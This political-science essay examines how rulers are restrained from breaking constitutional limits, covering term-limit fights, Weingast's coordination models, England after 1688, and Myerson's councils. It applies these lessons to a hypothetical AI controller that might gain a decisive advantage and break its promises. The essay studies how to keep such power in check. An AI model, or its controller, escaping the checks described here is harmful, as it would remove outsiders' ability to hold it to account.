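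### Five presidents and their judges

Colombia is the only country in the study where judges ended an attempt to get around term limits. They had allowed President Álvaro Uribe to amend the constitution once, so that he could serve a second term. Congress then approved a referendum on a third term, but the Constitutional Court struck it down on 26 February 2010. Seven of the nine judges found procedural faults. Five also held that allowing a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, and that only a constituent assembly could replace it. Some reports had put Uribe's approval as high as 90%, but he accepted the decision and left office.

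Obeying may have been easier for him because it did not hand power to his opponents. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, was ready to run and won the election that summer. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to leave if the constitution allows them to come back after a term away, and that the interval gives other parties time to grow stronger. The risk is that the president does come back, as Putin did in 2012.

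In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja wanted three more years and a new constitution without term limits. The existing one allowed two terms and prohibited any change to that rule. As Versteeg and colleagues recount, the Constitutional Court advised in May 2009 that a referendum on his plan would be unlawful, and he dissolved parliament soon after. In June the court annulled the plan. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed others and ruled by decree. He won the August referendum, which the opposition boycotted, with a reported 90% of the vote. Unions went on strike, West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. The next constitution restored the two-term limit and again made it unamendable, but the army suspended that constitution in 2023 when it overthrew an elected president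 in his first term.

In Honduras, politicians replaced judges before asking for a ruling on presidential term limits. The 1982 constitution banned presidents from ever being re-elected, made the ban unamendable and required the removal of any official who proposed lifting it. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after his opponents accused him of planning to lift the ban. In December 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. In 2015 the new judges declared the ban inapplicable, ruling that it violated human rights, including free expression and the right to take part in politics. Hernández won a disputed second term in 2017.

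The constitution of the Central African Republic put its two-term presidential limit beyond amendment. In September 2022 the Constitutional Court, under its president Danièle Darlan, annulled President Faustin-Archange Touadéra's decrees setting up a committee to write a new constitution. A month later he removed Darlan by decree, citing her retirement from her university post. A new court president took over, and in July 2023 a referendum approved a constitution with seven-year terms and no limit on their number, with 95% of the vote according to official results. Russian mercenaries from the Wagner group, who had helped Touadéra fight off rebels, were still in the country. In January 2026 the authorities declared him the winner of a third term.

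In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's supporters dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on 1 May 2021, the first day of a new parliament in which they had a two-thirds majority. The judges ruled their own dismissal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building. That September the new judges decided that a president could seek a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began. Bukele took leave at the end of 2023 and won again in February 2024 with more than 80% of the vote.

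An amendment then normally needed the approval of two successive parliaments. In January 2025 Bukele's party finished changing that rule so that three quarters of a single parliament could approve an amendment. On 31 July 2025 parliament used the new procedure to allow unlimited re-election, by 57 votes to 3, and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. Bukele's opponents could not do what opponents in Paraguay or Malawi had done, partly because a large majority of Salvadorans approved of him after his mass arrests had broken the street gangs.

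All four presidents who defeated or replaced their judges faced a limit that the constitution declared unamendable. Colombia's constitution had no such clause, and its judges had to infer one. Five cases prove little about such clauses in general, and countries that fear a president will overstay may be more likely to write them.

### Germany protects its court

A country can try to make its judges harder to replace. In 2015, Poland's new government passed a law requiring the Constitutional Tribunal to hear most cases in order of arrival and to annul statutes only by a two-thirds majority. When the Tribunal struck down that law the following March, the government refused to publish the judgment, so that it would not take official effect. Germany's Constitutional Court was vulnerable to similar changes, because an ordinary statute set the number of its judges, their terms and most of its procedure.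 A simple majority in the Bundestag could have created a third Senate of new judges and sent it the sensitive cases.

In December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to write the Federal Constitutional Court's basic structure into the constitution, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. A simple majority can no longer change the Court's two Senates, the number of judges, their single terms, their retirement at 68, the Court's right to adopt its own rules of procedure or the binding force of its decisions, because the Basic Law now fixes them all.

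The amendment left one important rule in ordinary law: each judge must win a two-thirds majority in the chamber that elects them. This rule forces the parties to agree on moderate candidates. But if lawmakers had entrenched it, a blocking minority could have stopped every appointment and any attempt to lower the threshold. Faced with Law's two dangers, German lawmakers preferred to leave the rule easier to change. To get around a blockade, they also allowed the other chamber to fill a seat if the responsible one fails to do so in time.

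A future majority could therefore abolish the two-thirds requirement by statute and appoint its own candidates without opposition support. This would take time, because the Bundestag fills eight of the sixteen seats and, with twelve-year terms, about three of those eight fall vacant in a normal four-year parliament. However, each Senate has four judges elected by the Bundestag, and a Senate that splits four to four cannot declare a law unconstitutional. A party that controlled those four seats could protect its laws without a majority on the Court.

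The amendment does nothing to ensure obedience either, but like Article 79(3), it leaves a determined government fewer lawful ways to get what it wants.

### The presidents who never tried

No court in the study defeated a determined president without help. Judges stopped one attempt in Colombia, but they depended on a president who chose to leave and on an army that showed no sign of keeping him in office.

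But the study covers only presidents who made an attempt, and they are not a random sample. Versteeg and colleagues think that presidents who cannot reach the amendment threshold seldom try, since failure would waste their time and damage their reputation. Their figures are consistent with this. All sixteen amendments to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen that added a term failed. Amendments to add a term probably failed more often because weaker presidents proposed them.

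Suppose a hundred presidents all want another term. Sixty retire because they expect the courts to refuse and the army to respect the refusal. The other 40 try to stay because they think they can control the judges. Of these, 25 succeed, protesters stop 14, and a court unexpectedly stops one. Anyone who looked only at attempts would conclude that courts had stopped one president in 40, when they had stopped 61 in 100.

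The same problem makes protest look more effective relative to courts than it is. A president can usually guess how his judges will vote, particularly if he appointed them, so he tends not to try when the court is hostile, and the data record no attempt. He cannot easily guess how many people will march on parliament, so hostile crowds show up in the data as failed attempts. A list of failures therefore reflects how often an enforcer surprised a president, as well as how strong it was.

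Researchers can't credit courts with every president who left on time, because some were tired or unpopular, or believed in the rule. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay on but hadn't tried because he knew it would never succeed. This is a clear case of deterrence, but Ghana's opposition and voters could have deterred him as well as its judges. Countries with respected courts usually also have competitive parties, a free press and a professional army, and comparisons between countries can't easily separate their effects.

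The behaviour of the presidents who did try is better evidence. Bukele's party removed the constitutional judges on the first day it held a two-thirds majority, and Hernández's allies replaced theirs more than two years before they needed the ruling. Tandja and Touadéra could have ignored an adverse judgment and held their referendums anyway, but they replaced judges first. They evidently thought that a ruling against them would weaken them, perhaps because officials, soldiers or foreign governments still listened to judges.

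An AI controller that had promised to leave the great questions open would probably make the same calculation in private. If ten years passed without a breach, outsiders could not tell whether a tribunal had deterred the controller, fear of its rivals had restrained it, or it had not yet wanted anything the promise forbade. They would learn more by watching for attempts to change the tribunal's membership, and they could do this before the promise was tested.

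## Rules that hold without an outside enforcer

Several of the presidents who wanted to overstay their terms replaced their judges first. Germany tried to prevent something similar in 2024 by writing its constitutional court's basic structure into the constitution. But those protections are also rules that somebody has to want to keep. Scholars usually explain why a government keeps an unwelcome promise by pointing to an institution such as a court, a central bank or a federal system. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the American constitutional lawyer Daryl Levinson asks why a government strong enough to break the promise would not also be strong enough to abolish the institution.

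Before the Federalists left office in 1801, they created new federal judgeships and filled them with their own supporters. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans, who had won the election, abolished the judgeships a year later, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into compliance.

The same puzzle arises over the right to vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Britain's nineteenth-century elite extended the vote because nobody would have believed a promise of reform. The elite could have reversed reforms once the crowds had gone home, but poorer people with the vote could keep demanding them. Levinson replies that it is unclear how crowds too weak to protect a reform could protect their right to vote.

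James Madison left a similar gap in his plan for the United States. He expected majorities to ignore a list of rights, which he called a "parchment barrier", and hoped that ambitious officials in separate branches of government would restrain each other. According to Levinson, this restraint works only if the officials have an interest in keeping the rules and the structure that gives them power is itself stable. Madison did not explain why either condition would hold. A senator may well care more about her party's programme than about the powers of the Senate, and will then help a president from her own party expand his powers.

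Levinson's way out of Hobbes's endless chain of judges is that people with different interests may each find it worthwhile to keep a rule as long as the others do, even without a final judge to enforce it. He collects several reasons why they might.

### Why the strong keep inconvenient rules

*Coordination* is one reason such rules hold. People who disagree about what to do may still prefer an agreed way of deciding to an endless fight. A party that loses an election may accept the result if the alternative is civil war. People will put up with more inconvenience to avoid a breakdown if it would do more harm. Everyone also learns from an election, at the same moment, who has lost. If the loser refuses to leave, his opponents share a grievance and a date around which to organise a revolt.

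*Reciprocity* works when the parties expect to meet again. Suppose two parties each gain 3 from every term in which both respect the rules. A party that cheats gains 5 that term, but the other side retaliates, and both get only 1 in each term after that. Cheating therefore gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later term, so it pays only if the party expects, on average, less than one further term. In a review of Levinson's article, Louis Michael Seidman (2012) gives the example of Democratic presidents, who leave on time partly because they fear that Republican presidents would otherwise stay on too. *Reputation* extends the idea to third parties. For example, a state that honours one treaty finds it easier to negotiate the next. But a controller that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage would expect few later terms in which others could punish it for cheating.

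People also make investments that would be worth much less under any other arrangement. Advocacy groups that have spent years hiring lawyers and learning how to win in court will defend the courts' authority, because they would otherwise have to build influence somewhere else. Political parties organised around a federal system or proportional representation resist changes to those systems for similar reasons. These investments usually grow with time, so an arrangement that survives its first decades becomes harder to remove. A new promise by an AI controller would have no such support.

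In *political feedback*, an arrangement strengthens its supporters or weakens its opponents. People who have gained the vote are unlikely to vote to give it up, and the politicians they elect need their support. Seidman adds that constitutional protection for free speech helped to create large media companies, which now have a stake in that protection. A ruler can also use feedback. By one account that Levinson cites, James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, used inflammatory rhetoric and redistribution to drive wealthier opponents out of the city, which left him with a friendlier electorate. An AI controller that shared profits with its partners would likewise create a group with reasons to keep the arrangement, but that group might have more reason to protect the controller's monopoly than its promise to consult everybody else.

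Habit also helps rules last, because people grow used to an arrangement and stop thinking of alternatives. Levinson thinks this inertia often protects an arrangement far more than its merits justify.

These forces can protect a policy as well as an institution, but Levinson suggests that institutions usually last longer because they produce many decisions that nobody can predict with certainty. He imagines a university department split into hostile factions that could not agree on any single appointment but may all accept an appointments committee. Each faction loses some votes and hopes to win others, and abolishing the committee would bring back the quarrels it was set up to end.

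A long reflection would have this advantage only in part. A council that governs in the meantime makes many decisions, so a member that loses one may stay in the hope of winning the next. But the final choice about humanity's values would happen only once. A member that expected to lose it would have no later decision to wait for, and so would have the most reason to leave or use force just as the council was about to finish its work. The council's designers might therefore do better to settle the largest questions in stages, or to leave losers room to live by their own values.

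### The sense of obligation

Levinson's explanation relies mostly on interests. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that it overlooks political morality. He draws on Aristotle's view of humans as political animals and argues that people may feel morally obliged to be ruled by what their community has decided is the public good. That outlook influenced the framers of the United States Constitution, and Chafetz thinks it still influences Americans.

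Officials sometimes follow rules that hurt their own side. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections in 2020, wanted Donald Trump to win, but refused when Trump asked him to "find" enough votes to reverse the result. Altering the count would have been a crime, so his refusal doesn't prove that conscience alone was enough. Cases where conscience was the only restraint are hard to find, because in a country where people believe in the rules, breaking them is usually dangerous as well as wrong.

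Seidman challenges Levinson by arguing that if fear of retaliation, vested interests and habit keep presidents from ruling by decree, they would do so even without a written constitution. He concludes that Levinson has shown constitutions to be unnecessary, and that Americans could safely stop obeying commands written more than two centuries ago. He concedes that a written constitution sometimes gives people a useful focal point, a solution that everybody expects everybody else to choose. This concession may be larger than it looks, since people who want to stop a ruler often fail because they cannot agree on when to act.

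### When a breach pays

Suppose that a ruler is considering whether to break a rule. If he succeeds he gains *G* compared with keeping it, and if somebody stops him he loses *L*. Let *p* be the chance that he is stopped. On average a breach brings him (1 − *p*)*G* and costs him *pL*, so he does better by keeping the rule when

(1 − *p*)*G* ≤ *pL*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

This is the *compliance condition*. To illustrate with invented numbers, if *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, the ruler keeps the rule when he faces at least a 25% chance (10/40) of being stopped. His opponents do not need to be likely to win, as long as he would lose much more by failing than he would gain by succeeding. If failure meant only a comfortable exile, and *L* fell to 10, they would need a 50% chance of stopping him.

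The gain matters as much as the penalty. The political scientist Barry Weingast, quoted by Econlib, observes that giving up power is dangerous where people lack liberty. A president who expects his successor to imprison him keeps both his office and his freedom by staying. If that raises *G* from 10 to 30 while *L* stays at 30, the required chance of stopping him doubles to 50%. Promising him safety in retirement would lower the requirement again, but it might also let him escape punishment for real crimes.

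The calculation can also include a sense of obligation. Suppose guilt or shame would lower the ruler's payoff by 4 if he broke his word, whether or not the breach succeeded. The required chance then falls from 25% to 15%, because his hoped-for gain drops from 10 to 6. Conscience can also raise *p* if soldiers and clerks refuse to carry out orders they think are wrong. Conscience does little to restrain a ruler who has convinced himself that the breach is his duty.

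The condition assumes a single calculating person who knows his chances, and few rulers fit that description exactly. A ruler is deterred by the *p* he believes in, so a president surrounded by flatterers may attempt something hopeless. He may also gamble for reasons unrelated to average gains. Still, Marletta's *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* presents a similar idea in the legal literature. It treats breakdown as a rational exit from an implicit contract once political actors see that obeying the constitution no longer serves them best. Advanced AI could change all three quantities, but the text of a constitution mainly affects *p*.

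### A ruler and two groups

The value of *p* usually depends on whether people who dislike a breach resist it together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. He argues that officials respect limits on their power only if doing so is in their own interest, which depends on how citizens would react to a breach. The simplest version of his model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses the same small society to ask why some constitutions give officials a reason to obey them.

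The ruler can survive the opposition of one group but not of both. To see what follows, suppose that each group starts with 10 and that the ruler can take 4 from a group by violating its rights. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it works. If both groups resist, the ruler takes nothing and falls from power, but if only one does, he gets away with it. These numbers are invented to show the logic. When the ruler attacks B alone, the groups end up with the following:

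| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stands aside | A 10, B 6 | A 10, B 5 |
| A resists | A 9, B 6 | A 9, B 9 |

A does better by not resisting, whatever B does, because it keeps 10 instead of 9. B can work this out and gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6. The ruler takes the 4, even though the two groups could have stopped him by giving up a total of 2.

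The ruler would run a greater risk if he attacked both groups at once. Each would be left with 6 if both gave in and 9 if both resisted, so each would join a revolt if it trusted the other to do the same. If he attacks one group at a time, the other has no immediate reason to help.

The groups can escape this trap if A looks further ahead. Suppose that if A abandons B now, B will never help A, and the ruler will take 4 from one of them every year. If A thinks it is as likely as B to be chosen, it expects to lose 2 a year on average. Spending 1 today to rescue B is then worth it, provided that A cares enough about the coming years. And if the ruler knows that the groups will defend each other, he has no reason to attack either, so neither has to spend anything.

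The ruler may respond by sharing what he takes. If he gives A 2 of every 4 he takes from B, A gains when B is the victim and loses only when A is. A can expect to do worse than under the pact only if it thinks it will be the victim more than a third of the time. A group that is sure the ruler will never target it has little selfish reason to help the victim. Divided societies are hard to protect for this reason, and because their groups often disagree about what their rights are.

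Even if groups A and B want to help each other, they need to recognise when the ruler has broken the rules. Suppose the constitution requires only that he govern fairly, and he imprisons B's leaders, claiming that they were plotting treason. A may believe him, and B may stay quiet because it expects A to believe him. A promise by both groups to resist tyranny is of little use if each waits for the other to identify it.

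A clear public rule can solve this problem. If the rule is that nobody may be held for more than three days without a hearing, A only has to count the days. It does not have to like B's leaders or know whether they are guilty. B knows that A can count the days, A knows that B knows this, and the ruler knows all of it too.

Suppose that each group, judging separately, recognises a breach of a vague rule 40% of the time and resists whenever it does. Both will then resist only 16% of the time, which is below the 25% needed to deter the ruler in the earlier illustration. If a precise rule raises each group's chance of recognising a breach to 90%, both will resist 81% of the time. The ruler's army and the groups' strength are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the wording of the rule.

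This is the strongest argument that constitutional text matters, and an answer to Seidman. Vested interests and fear of retaliation may create the will to resist, but people can still fail to use their power if they do not know when to use it. Madison made a similar point to Jefferson in 1788. He doubted that rights could restrain a majority, but wrote that against tyrannical officials they might serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

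But in the same letter, Madison predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would prevent the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's imprisonment. A clear rule helps people who want to resist a breach act together, but it doesn't help if most people want the breach.

A clear rule can also fail if it leaves out people whose help is needed to enforce it. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists three conditions for a constitution to enforce itself: the limits on the ruler must be publicly stated and sufficiently clear, the bargain must benefit both the ruler and the citizens who make it with him, and the terms must serve all the politically important groups. In the two-group society, a charter that protected only B would give A no reason to defend it, however precise its wording.

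The American election of 1800 may be an example of one group refusing to profit from an attack on another. Two years earlier, John Adams's Federalists had made it a crime to publish malicious attacks on the government, and prosecutors used the law against Jefferson's supporters. Weingast, in a passage quoted by Econlib, says that enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their party had abused its powers, and switched sides to remove Adams. Adams also faced a split in his party and lost New York narrowly, which makes his defeat weaker evidence for Weingast's account. The voters could also act through an election, without risking their lives.

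For an AI controller's promise, the two groups might be rival states, investors and employees, or members of a governing coalition. A promise such as "We will take no irreversible steps" would make it easy for the controller to act against one of them and assure the others that nothing important had happened. The groups could more easily organise around a rule that forbade the controller to train a more capable system without giving each named rival thirty days' notice. Such a rule would miss some dangerous steps and restrict some harmless ones, but a rule that tried to cover everything would be so vague that the rivals might never agree that anyone had broken it.

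### England after 1688

The Whigs and Tories of 1680s England provide a real test of these ideas. Early in the decade, Charles II and his Tory supporters drove the Whigs out of many town governments, and the Tories profited. His brother James II then lost the Tories' support. James, a Catholic, gave army commands and offices to other Catholics, although the Test Acts required officeholders to take communion in the Church of England. He also removed Tory officials who would not support him. In June 1688 seven leading men, including both Whigs and Tories, invited the Dutch ruler William of Orange to intervene. William landed with an army that November, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France.

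The episode fits the model quite well. Charles attacked one party with the other's support and kept his throne, while James turned both parties against him and lost it. The Test Acts may also have helped, because anyone could see that a Catholic colonel had not met their requirements. But Parliament wrote its main limits on the crown into the Bill of Rights of 1689 only after the two parties had combined, and with a foreign army in the country. The new text could help the parties combine again, but it can't explain how they did so the first time.

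The Bill of Rights barred the king from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Other arrangements made these rules hard to ignore. William was at war with France and badly needed money, and Parliament no longer granted the crown enough revenue for him to rule without it. Parliament also authorised military discipline only for short periods, so the crown had to keep coming back for renewal. A king who broke the rules risked losing his income and his army, and he knew from James's fate that he could lose his throne too.

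Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that these changes made the government's promises to its lenders believable. Earlier kings had often failed to repay. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds he owed London bankers. His need to borrow again had not stopped him, which counts against relying on reputation alone. After 1688 Parliament controlled the crown's finances, and judges became more independent. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

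PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* quotes North and Weingast as saying that a rule has very different economic effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise it. On their account, a king's promise to repay gives lenders little reassurance while he controls both the treasury and the courts, but it becomes worth money if he has to ask Parliament's permission.

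Economic historians have questioned how much changed in 1688. Gregory Clark (1996) examined returns on land and private loans over several centuries and found no sign that property became safer after the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest on British government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades. Wars seem to have affected it more than constitutional reforms did. These findings weaken the claim that lenders responded quickly to the new rules, and better fit the idea that a promise becomes credible gradually, as people watch a government keep it when doing so is difficult.

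David Stasavage's objection bears more directly on self-enforcing rules. North and Weingast explain why the king could not easily cheat lenders without Parliament's help, but not why Parliament would refuse to help him. Members could have voted to default and spared themselves the taxes. In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), Stasavage argues that the government's credibility depended on which coalition controlled Parliament. Many government creditors supported the Whigs, while many Tories were landowners whose taxes helped pay for the debt, so lenders had more reason to worry when the Tories were in power. Levinson describes this argument as a complement to North and Weingast's theory because it explains whose preferences made the commitment credible.

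The same institutions could therefore be more or less trustworthy depending on who held the votes inside them. The Bill of Rights was not formally entrenched, since a later Parliament could repeal it like any other statute. The limits on the crown lasted because Parliament, which had the legal power to remove them, also gained from them. The limits on Parliament itself were much weaker, and depended on its creditors' political allies and on the government's need to borrow for the next war.

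An AI company might similarly give its board control over the computing budget. This would restrain the chief executive, who would need the board's approval every year, and it would be closer to the English arrangement than a solemn promise is. But it would protect outsiders only as long as board members gained by protecting them. If all the members stood to get rich from a breach, they would have little reason to prevent it, just as a Parliament without creditors would have had little reason to make the Crown repay its debts.

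### Rights with organisations behind them

If constitutional text works by helping people resist together, it should work best for people who are already organised. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg test something close to this in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They compare what constitutions around the world promise with how governments behave. They distinguish rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming trade unions and political parties or practising a religion, from rights that people mainly hold as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture.

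Researchers have found that governments tend to respect organisational rights better where the constitution includes them. They find little or no such difference for individual rights. For example, a constitutional ban on torture does not, on average, seem to make torture less common.

Their explanation is that a union or a church has members, money and leaders who lose something when the government attacks it. It can hire lawyers and call its members out to protest without starting from nothing each time. A prisoner who has been tortured may have a much stronger moral claim, but he is alone, often held in secret, and most citizens do not expect to be next. In the two-group model, he is in group B, and group A probably does not know about him.

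Comparisons like this cannot fully separate the effect of the text from the strength of the organisations. A country with powerful unions may write a right to unionise into its constitution because the unions demanded it, and its government might have left them alone anyway. Secret abuses are also harder to measure than a ban on a political party. But if constitutional text restrained governments by itself, a ban on torture should work about as well as a right to form unions. The difference is easier to explain if the text needs someone to enforce it.

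The kind of organisation also seems to matter. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama model a ruler who faces ordinary citizens and political actors, meaning people whose support helps keep him in power. A political actor weakens him directly by joining the opposition. Ordinary citizens can only make it harder for him to govern, but if it becomes hard enough, political actors may desert him. Groups that include both are the most effective in the model. The alliance of students, clergy, business leaders and donors that stopped a third term in Malawi was similarly broad.

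A promise to let "humanity" decide its own future gives the right to everybody, so in practice no particular group holds it. That makes it closer to a ban on torture than to a right to form unions. The controller could strengthen the promise by naming bodies that must take part in the deliberation and letting them have their own staff, money and right to publish. Some of those bodies would need members inside the controlling company or government, such as engineers it could not do without. They would also need members of the public who would notice if the engineers stopped speaking out.

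## When rulers with no one above them have been bound

After 1688, English kings depended on Parliament for money. A dictator seems to face no such body, which makes him the nearest historical match to an AI controller that can override everyone else. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, a study of military rule in Chile, Barros notes that most scholars still agree with Hobbes that such a ruler cannot bind himself. Barros argues that this view fails where several people hold power together. Most dictators depend on generals, police chiefs or party bosses who could turn against them.

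### The ruler's allies

Boix and Svolik model this dependence in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. A ruler controls part of the power in a country, and many local notables control the rest. Suppose he has 30% and needs 60% to govern. He recruits allies who hold another 30% and promises them part of the proceeds, which may be money, government posts or policies they like. If he cheats them, they have no court to go to and can only rebel in favour of a challenger.

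Each ally has to guess what the others will do. An ally who stays loyal receives his promised share *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who rebels receives the challenger's offer, *θ*, minus a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction *ρ*\* of the allies join it. Because plotters talk in secret, each ally has a slightly different impression of the offer and doesn't know what the others have heard.

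An ally who is exactly undecided has no reason to expect one turnout more than another, so he puts the chance that a rebellion fails at *ρ*\*. Loyalty is then worth *ρ*\**b* to him and rebellion *θ* − *ρ*\**r*. The two values are equal when *θ* = *ρ*\*(*b* + *r*), and a rebellion succeeds if the challenger offers more than that.

Suppose that *b* is 1, *r* is 2, a challenger's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and 60% of the allies must join. If the ruler keeps his promise, the challenger has to offer more than 1.8, which happens 10% of the time. If he cheats, *b* drops to 0, an offer above 1.2 is enough, and the risk of a successful rebellion rises to 40%. But if the ruler has grown stronger, so that 90% of the allies must join, he can cheat all of them and still face a risk of only 10%.

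Secrecy makes the bargain harder to keep even when the allies are strong. In the model, some years are good and others are crises with nothing to share, but only the ruler sees the accounts. If the allies always believed his reports of a crisis, he would report one every year. They therefore sometimes have to rebel even when he has reported a crisis honestly, bringing down a government that both sides would have preferred to keep.

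A council, politburo or legislature that meets regularly lets the allies check the accounts themselves. It also sets rules that the ruler cannot break secretly, since everyone notices when he cancels a meeting. The allies can then save rebellion for real breaches. But the council gives them only information, and they still need enough force to act on it. Boix and Svolik conclude that rulers abandon such institutions once power within the coalition shifts markedly in their favour.

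The shift may become dangerous well before the ruler can govern alone. While he has 30%, the other notables hold 70% and could reach the necessary 60% without him. Once his share passes 40%, they can no longer replace him, although he still needs some of them to govern. A company whose AI systems had become essential to any workable government would be in this position, even if it still depended on the state for electricity and protection.

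Boix and Svolik report that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. The share with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s, and between 80% and 90% had a party throughout 1950 to 1990. These figures don't show how many of the legislatures restrained anyone, so Boix and Svolik also test what happens when the balance of power changes, using two indirect measures, how far a country's exports depend on a few goods and the end of the Cold War. A ruler with oil revenue presumably needs fewer allies, while one who has lost a superpower's backing needs more. Both measures affected whether dictatorships had legislatures in the direction the theory predicts. Leaders with institutions also stayed in office longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

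The Cold War test may have another explanation, since foreign donors began to demand elections and parliaments at about the same time. Allies strong enough to obtain a council may also be strong enough to keep a regime stable without one.

In the Soviet Politburo, one of the paper's historical cases, the balance of power between the leader and his colleagues shifted over time. The Politburo met almost weekly around 1930, when Stalin still had to persuade his colleagues. By the end of the decade he had had several of them shot, and the Politburo met only a few times a year. No later leader had the same hold over the others. In October 1964 the members of the Politburo, then called the Presidium, removed Nikita Khrushchev, who retired on a pension.

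### Why a leader might want supporters who can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that an ambitious leader, like his allies, has a reason to want a council. He needs supporters to win power, and they will fight for him only if they expect a reward. Once he has won, and until the next challenger appears, he can enjoy the revenue without the help of most of them. If nothing will stop him from cheating them then, they will foresee this and not fight for him.

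Myerson imagines an island that yields its ruler 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the side with more captains is more likely to win the battle. Fighting costs a captain 5. Suppose both sides have 30 captains, so each has an even chance. A captain will fight for a promised 2.5 a year, because the income he would receive before the next battle is worth 10 after discounting, and an even chance of 10 just covers his cost. The leader therefore owes his captains 75 of the 90 and keeps 15.

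For a leader who has just won, keeping this promise is worth 100 in total, including his prospects in later battles. If he keeps all 90 a year for himself until the next challenger defeats him, he gets 360. His captains can work this out, and will not join him unless something makes cheating less attractive. Myerson compares three ways of organising them:

| Relations among the captains | What happens if the leader cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
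|---|---|---|
| Each deals with the leader alone | That captain leaves | 12 captains |
| They meet in a "weak court" | All of them desert him at the next challenge | 16 captains |
| They meet in a "strong court" | They depose him at once | 38 captains |

Under a strong court, cheating brings the leader nothing instead of 360, so he keeps his word. He can then recruit the 30 captains, so his prospects before the first battle are worth 50. Without such a court, he recruits nobody and gets nothing. He is therefore better off giving his supporters a place to meet, compare grievances and remove him. They do not need formal proceedings. Myerson observes that a courtier's unexplained absence can warn the others that the leader has wronged him.

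An AI company that is still competing for engineers, investors and friendly governments has a similar reason to accept limits. A related paper, Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008), considers rulers who want investment but are tempted to seize it. Liberalising reassures investors and increases the ruler's revenue, but it also raises his risk of losing power, so he has to decide how far to liberalise.

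The bargain protects only the people whose support the leader needs. Myerson describes it as a contract between a leader and his active supporters, not the whole population. The islanders who pay the 90 a year have no seat in the court, and the captains may be happy for the leader to tax them more. Such a court would help enforce a promise to consult humanity only if some of its members wanted that promise kept.

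A leader who expects few challengers is also harder to bind. If challengers came once in 200 years instead of once in five, the stolen revenue would be worth about 1,640 instead of 360. By Myerson's formulas, a leader with a weak court could then not recruit anyone to fight a rival who had more than about eight captains, while leaders with strong courts would each recruit about 124 captains. Supporters who can only threaten to withhold help in a future contest have little influence over a leader who doesn't expect one, so they must be able to remove him now.

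Replacing the leader with an oligarchy of equals creates a different problem. Each new member takes an equal share of the proceeds, so the existing members would rather stay few. In the island example, they settle on 18 captains instead of 30, and when challengers are rare enough, they have no reason to maintain a force. A coalition of AI developers that no longer feared competitors might also be reluctant to admit new members.

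Myerson's leader could still try to dissolve the court after his victory. In the model this fails because the captains would take it as a sign that he was about to cheat them, and each would abandon him, expecting the others to do the same. The leader's power therefore depends partly on what people believe about one another. Boix and Svolik accept that this is possible but doubt that shared expectations decide many real rebellions, because the stakes are so high. They think resources and rewards matter more. If Myerson is right, founding a court can create a new restraint, whereas if Boix and Svolik are right, it mostly helps people use power they already have.

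### Chile under the junta

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. The commanders of the army, navy and air force and the head of the national police formed a junta, led by the army's commander, General Augusto Pinochet. Most people, including scholars, came to regard the regime as Pinochet's personal dictatorship. Barros disputes this, citing the junta's minutes, which a retired officer lent him. The meetings had been secret, so outsiders had to infer how the regime worked from its public decisions.

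In 1974 and 1975 Chile's commanders agreed on rules for sharing power. Pinochet became president and controlled the executive, while the junta kept the power to make laws. The junta had to decide unanimously, so any commander could block a law. Barros traces this arrangement to the long independence of the three services. None of the commanders wanted another to be able to rewrite the rules at will.

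When the commanders agreed, though, nothing restrained them. Chile's courts kept working after the coup but did not protect the people whom the regime arrested and tortured. The regime's agents killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people. The unanimity rule also did not always protect a dissenting commander. In July 1978 Pinochet and the other two commanders removed the head of the air force, Gustavo Leigh, who had often opposed Pinochet. But the air force kept its seat and veto, which passed to Fernando Matthei.

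The 1980 constitution settled another quarrel within the junta. Pinochet had tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself, and the navy and air force commanders had stopped him. According to Barros, the constitution therefore left the junta's structure unchanged, and to outsiders it appeared only to prolong Pinochet's rule. It made him president for eight years from March 1981. The commanders would then nominate a candidate for another eight-year term, whom voters would accept or reject.

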